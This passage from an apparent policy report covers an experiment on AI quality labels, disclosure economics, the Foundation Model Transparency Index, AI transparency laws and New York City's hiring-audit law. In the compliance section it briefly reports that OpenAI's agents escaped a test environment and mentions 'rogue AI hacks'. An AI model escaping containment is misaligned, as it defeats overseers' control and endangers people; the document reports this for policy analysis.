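The models in the earlier sections assume that users who can cheaply tell a safe product from an unsafe one will adopt the safe one. Erlei and colleagues tested this assumption with 330 people, who made decisions for small sums of money and could delegate any decision to an AI system. One of the three tasks was the travel agency's problem of telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The other two were judging whether a photograph of skin showed signs of cancer and deciding whether to approve a loan.

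### How the experiment worked

Each participant made ten decisions on each task, and each correct one earned 30 coins, worth about 10 pence. For every decision, participants could answer alone or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Anyone who delegated had to accept the system's answer without seeing it first. The screen then showed whether the answer was right.

Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15% of the time. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group, and the researchers didn't tell participants how many.

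Six groups had 50 people each. Three of them saw only the systems' names. The other three could move the mouse over a system to see its accuracy score on a test, which was close to either 65% or 90%. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones. These high-scoring bad systems represented systems that do well on a test but fail on new cases because their training data was poor, such as a review detector that its developer trained and tested on easy examples. A seventh group, of 30 people, faced nine bad systems and one good one. They saw both the accuracy score and the quality of the training data, which together revealed the good system.

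The pool changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good system and stay with it. Participants could only learn how common bad systems were.

### What an accuracy label is worth

In the middle market, six of the ten systems are bad, so a system chosen at random has a 40% chance of being good. If the user picks a system with a high accuracy score, the chance rises to about 67%, because all four good systems and two of the six bad ones have high scores.

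This is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. If u is the share of bad systems and t is the share of those that pass the accuracy test, the chance that a high-scoring system is good is

**(1 − u) / (1 − u + tu)**

In the middle market, that is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2). The label therefore raises the expected accuracy of the chosen system from 45% to 65%. Erlei and colleagues assumed, based on earlier studies, that people deciding alone would be right 55% of the time and earn 16.5 coins per decision. The expected earnings from delegating are 13.5 coins without the label, 3 fewer than deciding alone, and 19.5 coins with it, 3 more than deciding alone.

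The same calculation gives the figures for the other markets. Gains are in coins per decision, compared with deciding alone.

| Bad systems in ten | Chance of a good system, no label | Gain, no label | Chance of a good system, high score | Gain, high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 3.75 | 87.5% | 7.7 |
| 6 | 40% | −3 | 67% | 3 |
| 9 | 10% | −9.75 | 25% | −6.4 |

With full information, the gain is 10.5 coins in any of these markets. (The paper prints somewhat different figures for the markets with three and nine bad systems, but the signs are the same.)

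Delegating to an AI system is worthwhile when the chance that the system is good is above 53%. Without labels, this means fewer than 47% of systems must be bad. With the accuracy label, the limit rises to 72%, so even an imperfect label can make a rather bad market worth using. In the worst market, where nine in ten systems are bad, the label would help only if fewer than about a tenth of the bad systems passed the test, but a third of them do.

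An average participant who cared only about money would therefore always delegate when three systems are bad, delegate only with labels when six are bad, and delegate only with full information when nine are bad.

### Better choices, but no more delegation

In the middle market, participants with and without labels together delegated about 48% of decisions, although the label should have moved people from never delegating to always delegating. Erlei and colleagues found no significant difference in delegation between the two groups in any of the three markets. The labels did change which systems people chose.

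| Bad systems in ten | Decisions delegated, both groups | Delegations to bad systems, no label | Delegations to bad systems, accuracy label | Extra coins per task with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 32.1% | 5.5% | 36.4 |
| 6 | 48% | 56.6% | 34.6% | 23.8 |
| 9 | 33% | 92.2% | 84.5% | 8.0 |

The extra earnings amount to about 1.2 more correct decisions out of ten in the best market and 0.8 in the middle one. In the worst market, the gain of 8 coins was too small to distinguish from chance.

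The finding on delegation is less precise than the one on choices. For someone in the middle market who would delegate half of all decisions without labels, the 95% confidence interval for the rate with labels runs from about 31% to 64%. This is consistent with a moderate effect in either direction, but not with the jump that the theory predicts. There was one sign of higher adoption in the market with three bad systems, where the label raised the share of people who delegated every decision in a task by 16 percentage points.

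Erlei and colleagues conclude that people use labels less well when bad systems are common. By their reckoning, participants with labels chose bad systems 15 percentage points too often in the middle market and 55 points too often in the worst. These figures seem to take as their standard the high-scoring bad systems' share of the whole pool, which is 20% and 30%. But someone who picks only among high-scoring systems will still hit a bad one 33% of the time in the middle market and 75% of the time in the worst. By that standard, participants in the middle market did almost as well as the label allowed, and those in the worst market were about 10 points off. Most of the decline comes from the label, which carries less information when few systems are good. (In the best market, participants chose bad systems less often than the 12.5% that the label alone would allow, which is hard to explain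 from the design.)

The paper also slightly overstates the label's effect by describing it as strong enough to offset a doubling of the number of bad systems. Without labels, going from three bad systems to six cost participants about 39 coins per task, but the label recovered about 25 of them.

Experience was a poor substitute for labels. Participants without labels saw the result of all 30 decisions, but they overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Their estimates did not improve significantly, and their delegation moved in the right direction only slowly. Someone who started by delegating half of all decisions would delegate about 67% by the last round in the best market and 39% in the worst, where it was best to delegate none.

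### Why people refused a system they knew was good

In the seventh group, one system in ten was right 90% of the time, and the labels showed which one. These participants delegated 57.7% of their decisions, compared with about a third in the same market with less information. They would have earned the most by delegating every decision. On average, they each earned 147 coins less than that, a loss of nearly a fifth. They also picked a bad system in 7.7% of delegations, so some either misread the labels or ignored them.

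Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may be overconfident in their own judgement, like to stay in control, or distrust AI for reasons that labels don't address. The experiment tested none of these explanations. Risk aversion, which the paper also mentions, can't explain the choices of anyone who believed the labels. Both options pay either 30 coins or nothing, so a 90% chance of being right is better than a 55% chance no matter how much a person dislikes risk.

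Across all the groups, people delegated less if they were more familiar with a task or enjoyed engaging with technology. Self-rated knowledge of AI made no measurable difference. The low stakes may also have affected delegation, because 147 coins is only about 49 pence. Some participants may have preferred doing the task they had signed up for to clicking the same button 30 times.

### What this means for the models

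In the full-information group, the checking cost k was only a mouse movement, yet people turned down the good system in about two out of five decisions. Others adopted when they should have refused. So making information easier to get does not automatically lead to adoption, and a model that predicts adoption from k alone will probably overstate the effect of lowering k.

This reluctance also weakens the reward for safety. In the first section's example, safety paid off once 25% of users checked. If users adopted only 58% of the time even when they had no reason to refuse, each developer would sell less, and safety would pay off only once 43% of users checked.

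The results on choices give the models more support, because the labels shifted demand strongly towards good systems. In the middle market, participants chose the average good system about 1.15 times as often as the average bad one without labels, and 2.8 times as often with them. In the market with three bad systems, labels raised the ratio from slightly below 1 to about 7. A label can therefore give developers a reason to improve their systems even if total adoption stays the same.

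But the label rewards whatever it measures. If participants with labels mostly avoided low scores, bad systems with high scores sold about as well as good ones. Developers of those bad systems have no reason to pay for better data, and developers with low scores have an incentive to train for the test. In the middle market, the label stops making delegation worthwhile once more than about 58% of bad systems pass.

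### Where a real market differs

No developer in the experiment could do any of this, because the systems and their scores were fixed. The best evidence on how sellers respond comes from other markets. Erlei and colleagues cite studies in which prominent hygiene grades led restaurants to improve and drew customers to the better ones, while public report cards led some healthcare providers to be selective about which patients they treated. An AI company could similarly choose tests on which its product does well.

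Prices were also fixed, so the experiment cannot show whether labels would keep good systems on the market. The "price" of delegating to any system was the 16.5 coins that a participant could expect to earn alone. If developers instead charged for each use, a user in the middle market would value an unlabelled system at up to 13.5 coins, a high-scoring one at 19.5 and a low-scoring one at 4.5. A good system that costs 16 coins to supply would then survive with labels but disappear without them, as in Akerlof's used-car example.

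The labels were also truthful. In the middle market, a system with a high score really did have a two-thirds chance of being good, and participants knew how often bad systems passed. Users of real products rarely know how often a good test result is misleading.

Reading the labels was nearly free, but the amounts at stake were so small that even a slight cost would have mattered. In the middle market, the label was worth at most 3 coins (about a penny) per decision to an average participant. Participants looked at the most labels in the market with nine bad systems, where the accuracy score was least useful. If they had been charged for each look, they would have spent the most in that market, on information that should not have changed most participants' decision to answer alone.

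A bad system in the experiment was right only 15% of the time on yes-or-no questions, worse than a coin flip, and such a product would be easier to spot than a slightly unreliable one. Participants could also only delegate or refuse, whereas the travel agency could read the program's verdict on a review and then overrule it. Partial reliance might appeal to some of the people who refused to delegate. The full-information group was small and faced only one kind of market, so its 57.7% is not a general estimate of how many people will use an AI system they know to be good.

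### Other experiments on labels and certificates

Most experiments on AI labels ask people about an invented product, and they tend to find larger effects on adoption. An early example, *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023), surveyed 302 people and found that labels raised trust and willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum et al., 2026) reports three experiments of this kind, with 128, 232 and 846 participants. Participants imagined, for example, applying for a job at a company that screened candidates with an AI system. Some saw a label certifying the system as trustworthy. On a seven-point scale, the label raised the stated intention to use such systems by 1.1 points in the first experiment and by 2.2 in the second. A version listing seven criteria for trustworthy AI raised it by 2.5. The first two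 experiments recruited participants through social media and direct messages, mostly young people living in Germany. In the third, with a representative British sample, the more detailed label raised the intention by only about 0.55 points. It worked about equally well for job applications and music recommendations, unlike in the survey by Scharowski et al.

These results conflict with those of Erlei and colleagues on whether labels increase adoption. Paid choices are better evidence on that point, even when the payment is small, because people risk nothing by saying they would use a system. The designs also differ, in that participants in the rating experiments judged one system with or without a label and couldn't choose to do the work themselves, which many people in the paid experiment preferred. In both kinds of experiment, people favoured the system with the better label. Only the paid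 experiment can show whether they were right to do so, because the products in the rating experiments were invented and had no actual quality.

Not all rating experiments find an effect. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), which concerns certificates for automated investment advice, cites earlier studies in which labels did not change trust. It also describes a possible "trust tipping point", above which a system already seems trustworthy enough that a label adds nothing.

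A label can also affect products that don't have one. In the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, people who had seen a certified system trusted an uncertified one less. This could hurt small developers who make good products but cannot afford the fixed cost of certification. The experiment probably shows the effect at its strongest, because the researchers told participants that the second system had no certificate, which sellers rarely disclose.

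People may assume that a product without a label is average when nobody points out that the label is missing. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label for low, medium or high trustworthiness. Higher grades raised people's trust in a product, their intention to use it and how much money they thought it was worth. Participants rated products without a label about the same as those with a medium grade. This fits the paid experiment, where people without labels were too pessimistic about the good market and too optimistic about the bad ones. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer who expects a low grade would then do better not to publish one.

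All these ratings come from people who had not yet used the product. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises an online experiment that measured trust before and after 644 participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before use, participants trusted a certified system somewhat more than an uncertified one (3.53 versus 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant. Afterwards, trust depended mainly on how reliable the system had been. A certified system that performed badly fell further short of expectations than an uncertified one, and this disappointment lowered trust. But when the system was unreliable, the certificate also made people more likely to follow its correct advice.

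## What AI companies disclose voluntarily and under law

In the experiment on quality labels, every labelled system carried a truthful score. Outside the laboratory, developers mostly decide for themselves what to publish. The simplest economic theory predicts that nearly all of them, not only the best, will publish something.

### Why sellers should disclose, and why many do not

Suppose that product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that each developer knows the quality of its own product, and that users pay an amount equal to the quality they expect. Developers can publish their quality for free, in a form that users can verify. If only developers above 0.9 publish, users will expect a silent developer's product to be worth 0.45, the average of the rest. Developers between 0.45 and 0.9 then gain by publishing too. After they publish, users expect a silent developer's product to be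 worth only 0.225, so the next group publishes, and this continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling. If unravelling worked in AI markets, the checking cost k would hardly matter, because users could treat any developer that published nothing as the worst.

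Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) added a cost of disclosure, d. This could be the expense of producing and verifying the information, or the damage from letting rivals see it. A developer of quality x now keeps x − d if it publishes. If all developers below some threshold T stay silent, their products sell for the average, T/2. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so T − d = T/2, which gives

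**T = 2d**

In the model, the worst 20% of developers don't disclose when disclosure costs 0.1, and the worst 60% don't when it costs 0.3. At 0.5 or more, nobody does. In Smith's general version, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, disclosure stops once the cost reaches the gap between the best quality and the average.

The share of developers that stay silent is twice the disclosure cost, d, because mediocre developers can stay silent along with bad ones, which raises the average quality of the silent group. When d is 0.3, a silent developer's product sells for 0.3. A developer of quality 0.5 would keep only 0.2 if it published, so it stays silent.

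The cost of disclosure also reduces the reward for safety. With d still at 0.3, a developer that raises its product's quality from 0.2 to 0.5 doesn't disclose and earns nothing extra. One that raises it from 0.2 to 0.8 gains 0.2, but would gain 0.6 if users could see quality for free.

Most of these models treat quality as fixed, so disclosure only moves money from worse sellers to better ones, and any spending on it is a waste for society. *A More General Framework to Analyze Whether Voluntary Disclosure is Insufficient or Excessive* (Celik, 2014) finds exceptions. Sellers may disclose too little if some products are so poor that no buyer would want them, since buyers may then avoid undisclosed products that are worth having. AI products fit this exception fairly well, because an unsafe one can be worth less than nothing.

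Sellers may also stay silent when disclosure is free. In Ronald Dye's 1985 model, some sellers have no information about their own quality and cannot prove that they have none, so buyers can't tell them from sellers withholding bad news. If one developer in five has never tested its product, the worst 31% of those that have tested can safely stay silent. If half have never tested, that share rises to 41%.

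Restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, provide a test of the theory because they can choose whether to have their hygiene grade posted online. The inspection has already taken place, so posting should cost very little. Yet Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade. Among restaurants with an A, the better ones disclosed less often, which Bederson and colleagues think was a way of showing confidence. Low costs are therefore not always enough to get businesses to disclose.

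### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model, such as the one behind the travel agency's review detector, is a large general-purpose AI model on which other companies build products. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored the companies that make these models on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies.

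The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point: 34 cover the resources used to build the model (such as data and computing power), 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it. Two researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then correct errors or publish more information, which raised their scores by 9.7 points on average.

The last column of the table adds up ten of the indicators, five on a model's risks and five on the measures the company took against them.

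| Company | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 | Risks and safeguards (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | 9 |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | down less than 10 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | 7 |
| Google | 41 | −6 | 3 |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | new | 2 |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | new | 0 |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | 1 |
| Midjourney | 14 | new | 0 |
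| xAI | 14 | new | 0 |

The total score could mislead a user worried about safety. Writer scores twice as high as OpenAI overall but discloses less about risks and safeguards. Companies also earn each point for answering a question, whatever the answer, so a company with a dangerous model could score 100 by being completely open about it.

Companies' disclosures lean towards good news. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has seen the questions may do well on the test but badly in use, much like the high-scoring bad systems in the experiment on labels.

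### How much of the decline is real

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025. About half of the fall came from adding four companies to the index, with an average score of 21.5. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by only five to six points, from about 55 to 49. The remaining three points or so came from the removal of companies that had scored above average.

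Even the drop of five to six points overstates the change in behaviour, because the researchers changed the indicators. Only nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and several of the others became stricter. For instance, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of its model's capabilities, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

The scores also depend on how the researchers gathered information. All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025, so the researchers searched for public information about them. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they revealed things outsiders could not have found. Mistral also changed its flagship from a model anyone could download to one it keeps on its own servers, which lowers its score on a few indicators.

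Still, some companies withdrew information. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported the size of its training data and OpenAI named its computing provider, but neither did so in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also found that companies were less willing to submit reports, with 74% of those contacted agreeing in 2024 and 30% a year later. Transparency therefore did decline, but probably by much less than the headline figure of 17 points.

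The 2025 edition, published that December, is still the latest. Its scores therefore predate most of the legal duties described below.

### Why companies stay silent

**Trade secrets** are the reason companies give most often for withholding information. Google told the researchers that figures on computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors work out its methods. Smith describes this kind of disclosure cost, in which good news about a company also helps its rivals. He cites studies of other industries in which companies removed details from contracts they had to file and managers declined to answer questions about amounts and locations.

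The scores fit this explanation. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose training methods are presumably valuable to rivals, each earned at most three of the 34 points for resources. IBM earned all 34, but its model cost only about $10 million to build, so it may have had less to protect. The pattern could also arise if famous companies feel less need to prove themselves, as the best restaurants in Maricopa County apparently did.

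Fear of lawsuits could explain why AI companies disclose so little about their training data. They averaged 15% on the five indicators that describe the data. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, and a detailed list of sources would help other copyright owners sue. Lawsuits are a weaker explanation for why only IBM named the data it had licensed, although news outlets have reported many such deals. A company has less to fear from owners it has paid, but it may worry that listing licensed data would help those it hasn't paid.

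Results of risk tests could likewise become evidence against a company. Wan and colleagues suggest this is one reason companies say less about risks than about capabilities, but they have no direct evidence for it.

**Staff time** seems the weakest of the three explanations. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part, while the much smaller AI21 Labs and Writer filled in all 100 answers within the four to six weeks allowed. Another company did decline because its team was too busy. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes reports on the models that companies use internally, but leaves out the staff and other resources that reporting would take. A reliable estimate of this part of d would be useful, particularly for small developers.

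Companies may also stay silent because disclosure earns them too little. In the index, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that sell mainly to consumers averaged 22.5. A business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks and often has staff who can read a technical report. Four companies are a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39. But the difference makes sense, because unravelling requires buyers to become suspicious when a seller says nothing. One of the experiments on labels suggests that consumers may not react this way.

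### Model cards and system cards

A model card is a short document that typically describes what an AI model is for, how it did on tests and where it fails. A system card covers a whole product, including the safeguards around the model. Both are meant to make it easier for readers to assess AI products, especially when the cards of rival products report results on the same test.

Even experts struggle to find information that companies don't publish in a good standard form. For the six companies that didn't write their own reports, Wan and colleagues searched for the answers and then had an AI agent repeat the search. The agent found relevant information that the experts had missed on an average of 13 of the 100 indicators per company, while the experts found more than the agent on eight. So even when a company publishes information, checking it can take users a lot of work.

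Forms can make companies' disclosures more consistent. In 2025, researchers gave companies an example of a good answer to each question, and the answers became more alike. IBM, for example, listed its model's scores for seven kinds of harm directly in its report. Earlier answers had often only pointed to long documents.

The cards are weak because companies choose what goes into them. Six of the 13 companies earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and design, although many of the 13 publish a card or technical report. Companies can also disclose less about later models. In its system card for GPT-4, OpenAI explained in some detail how it detected and punished misuse, but it disclosed much less about this in the card for o3, a later model.

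Companies also choose when to disclose. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Google released its model card for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether the company had kept its public promises. When a card appears weeks after a model's release, people who adopt the model on release day have to decide without it.

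### What the laws require

California passed the first US state law on the most advanced AI models, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). According to its text, as quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), the major developers already published safety frameworks, but not all of this reporting was consistent and sufficient. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the two laws' definitions, duties and enforcement as nearly identical. The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

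| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| For the public | Safety framework, report on each new model | Safety framework, report on each new model | Summary of training data |
| For the authorities | Serious incidents, risks from internal use | Serious incidents, risks from internal use | Technical documentation, safety framework for the riskiest models |
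| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must explain how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk", which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* summarises as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The agency's review detector could mislead all its clients without coming near that threshold, so the law gives ordinary users little information about everyday failures.

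The EU's fines are much larger, but its rules give the public less information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that developers of the riskiest models can comply by signing a code of practice and sending their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California requires developers to publish the frameworks. Sending a framework only to a regulator may help with inspections, but it doesn't lower k for users. The public summary of training data is more useful to them, and it covers the subject on which companies disclose least.

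CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has opposed state regulation of these models, and KPMG (2026) warns that some state laws may face legal challenges. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports the laws, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### How large a fine has to be

The simple model of disclosure shows what a fine for silence would do. If a silent developer pays f, the developer at the threshold compares T − d with T/2 − f, so

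**T = 2(d − f)**

With a disclosure cost of 0.3, a fine of 0.1 reduces the share of developers who stay silent from 60% to 40%. A fine of 0.3 reduces it to zero, because unravelling starts again once silence costs as much as disclosure. A fine equal to the disclosure cost is therefore enough to make even a developer with a terrible product disclose.

California's maximum fine of $1 million probably exceeds the cost of staff time for one report. But the full cost of disclosure, d, could be far higher if a company reveals a trade secret or faces a lawsuit. The fine is also at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of a company large enough to have the full duties, though bad publicity may add to the penalty. For a company with €10 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be €300 million, which is much more likely to outweigh the benefits of silence.

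### Whether companies comply

The clearest dispute over SB 53 so far concerns OpenAI. In May 2026, the company published the framework that the law requires, in which it promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control over the AI. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accuses OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times by releasing models, including GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, without assigning them these tiers.

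OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal framework and put GPT-6 Astra in the highest category for cyberattacks. But according to the Midas Project, that framework includes no assessment for loss of control. This omission matters more than the missing tier numbers because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment in July.

SB 53 lets companies write their own safety rules and then requires them to follow those rules. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI kept its promise only because the promise was specific. It would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise merely to "consider relevant risks," so the law gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the rules vague.

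Vagueness is already a problem with another Californian law, AB 2013. It requires developers to describe their training data, but they can comply without telling readers much. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all posted documents, which varied greatly in detail. Google used one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. xAI objected that disclosure would give others a "roadmap" to its methods.

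Evidence from Europe is less direct. In the 2025 index, companies that had signed at least part of the EU's code scored 11 points higher on average than those that hadn't, but excluding IBM reduces the gap to four. Wan and colleagues doubt that the code affected the scores, because the EU published it midway through their work. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, later graded the documentation of 39 models against 21 criteria based on the AI Act, without determining whether anyone had broken the law. The average was 26.9 out of 42. A Swiss model designed with the Act in mind scored highest, at 38, while a smaller version of it scored 32.

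SB 53 has another gap in coverage. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply to the OpenAI hack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake.

The theory of unravelling also assumes that users can verify what developers publish. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as a system in which companies disclose their practices and government bodies can check their claims, but add that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* acknowledges that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check, but argues that companies have little incentive to do so because their published statements could later be used against them. That deterrent works only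 if someone eventually discovers the truth. According to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law Illinois passed in mid-2026 requires an independent audit, while California and New York do not require one.

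## New York City's audit law for hiring software

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in 2021, has required independent audits of software that helps employers choose among job applicants or candidates for promotion. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), New York was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. The audit is narrow and fairly cheap, and employers must publish the results, so the law is a useful test of how much outsiders can learn from such an audit.

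### Whom the law covers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that the law applies to employers and employment agencies filling jobs based at a New York office, including remote jobs attached to one. If the travel agency had an office there and used AI to rank applicants, it would have to comply, but the company that sold it the software would not.

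An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. The auditor cannot work for the employer or the software vendor, or have a financial interest in either, but needs no approval from the city. The employer must post a summary of the audit with its date, the source of the data, the results for each group and the number of people whose group is unknown. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualities the tool assesses.

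The law imposes fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day for a missing audit, summary or notice, but not for bias. Under this law, an employer whose audit shows severe bias can publish the result and keep using the tool, although separate laws against discrimination still apply.

### What the impact ratio measures

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Auditors calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

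US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The women's ratio in the example is exactly 0.8. But with so few applicants, a tool that treated both sexes alike would produce a gap of ten or more people about one time in six.

Some tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, object that this misses differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men score above the median, but the top 20 are all men. The impact ratio is 1, indicating equal rates, but an employer that interviews only the top 20 will interview no women.

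The ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job, so choosing applicants at random would produce a ratio close to 1. The required audit also leaves out age and disability, and the auditor may omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

Missing data can greatly change the impact ratio. Suppose another 25 people applied in the example without giving their sex, and all of them were women. The women's selection rate would be 40/125 if the tool rejected them all and 65/125 if it selected them all, so the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.64 to slightly above 1. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, applied this method to the 116 audits they could find by November 2024. Some demographic data was missing in 83% of them. In the worst case, where everyone with missing data belonged to the same group, 70% of the impact ratios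 they could test this way might have been below 0.8. If those people instead resembled the other applicants, the figure was 28%.

An audit may also reveal little about the employer that posts it. Auditors can pool data from several employers, and an employer using a tool for the first time can rely on an audit that contains none of its own data. When there is too little real data, auditors can use test data, for which the city has set no requirements. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used a random number generator to create applicants' scores. Such scores tend to look fair regardless of how the tool treats real people.

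### A search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed pages of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

| | Employers | Audits posted | Notices posted |
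|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not hiring there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample leaned towards professional jobs because it came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates. The researchers also added employers whose audits they had already found, so the 5% posting rate is probably too high for employers in general.

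The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for notices and 19 looking for audits, and often found nothing. The search time per employer, k, was up to half an hour. Someone applying for 50 jobs could spend 25 hours searching and find two or three audits. A central register would remove most of this search time, but the city has none. Wright and colleagues also judged that none of the audits explained enough to help a person decide whether to apply.

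### Why a missing audit is not proof of a violation

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion.

The law applies if the travel agency gives the software's score a weight of 40%, the interview 30% and references 30%. If the agency swaps the weights of the score and the interview, the law no longer applies, even though the software is the same and may reject the same people. Nobody outside the agency can see the weights, and the agency itself decides whether the law applies.

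Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a posted audit has broken the law. The employer may have no such tool, or may have decided that its tool is exempt. It may not know about the law or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have posted the audit where the students didn't look, or may have paid for one and kept it private.

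The posting rate therefore can't be turned into a compliance rate. If 5% of employers post an audit, the compliance rate is 50% when a tenth of employers use a covered tool, but only 10% when half do. As in Dye's model of disclosure, employers with bad news can stay silent because they look the same as employers with nothing to report.

The employers' replies suggest that exemptions matter a lot. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three used such tools elsewhere but avoided using them for New York jobs because of the law. The replies are few and nobody verified them, so they don't show how many of the 23 were right.

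### What the auditors said

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of covered tools until most companies considered theirs exempt. The interviewees also disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor.

Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors. The law places the duty on the employer, not the vendor, but the employer usually rents the software, and the vendor holds the model and its training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules leave it largely to auditors to work out how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor who can't get the data may have to settle for whatever the client provides.

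Several auditors said they had audited tools covered by the law for clients who then declined to post the results. Some also thought that many or even most tools on the market fall below the four-fifths threshold. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. (The paper gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, but nine of 386 below it would make the share about 98%.) Selective posting could explain the difference, but so could errors in the audits or auditors overestimating how common bias is.

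Gerchick and colleagues' later, larger collection looks less favourable, as 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because a full audit has up to 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations), so a small share of low ratios can be spread across many audits.

Employers have a reason to hide a low ratio because a rejected applicant could use it in a discrimination lawsuit. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise clients that breaking the audit law is less risky than publishing a low ratio.

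### The State Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an account of the findings by the law firm DLA Piper.

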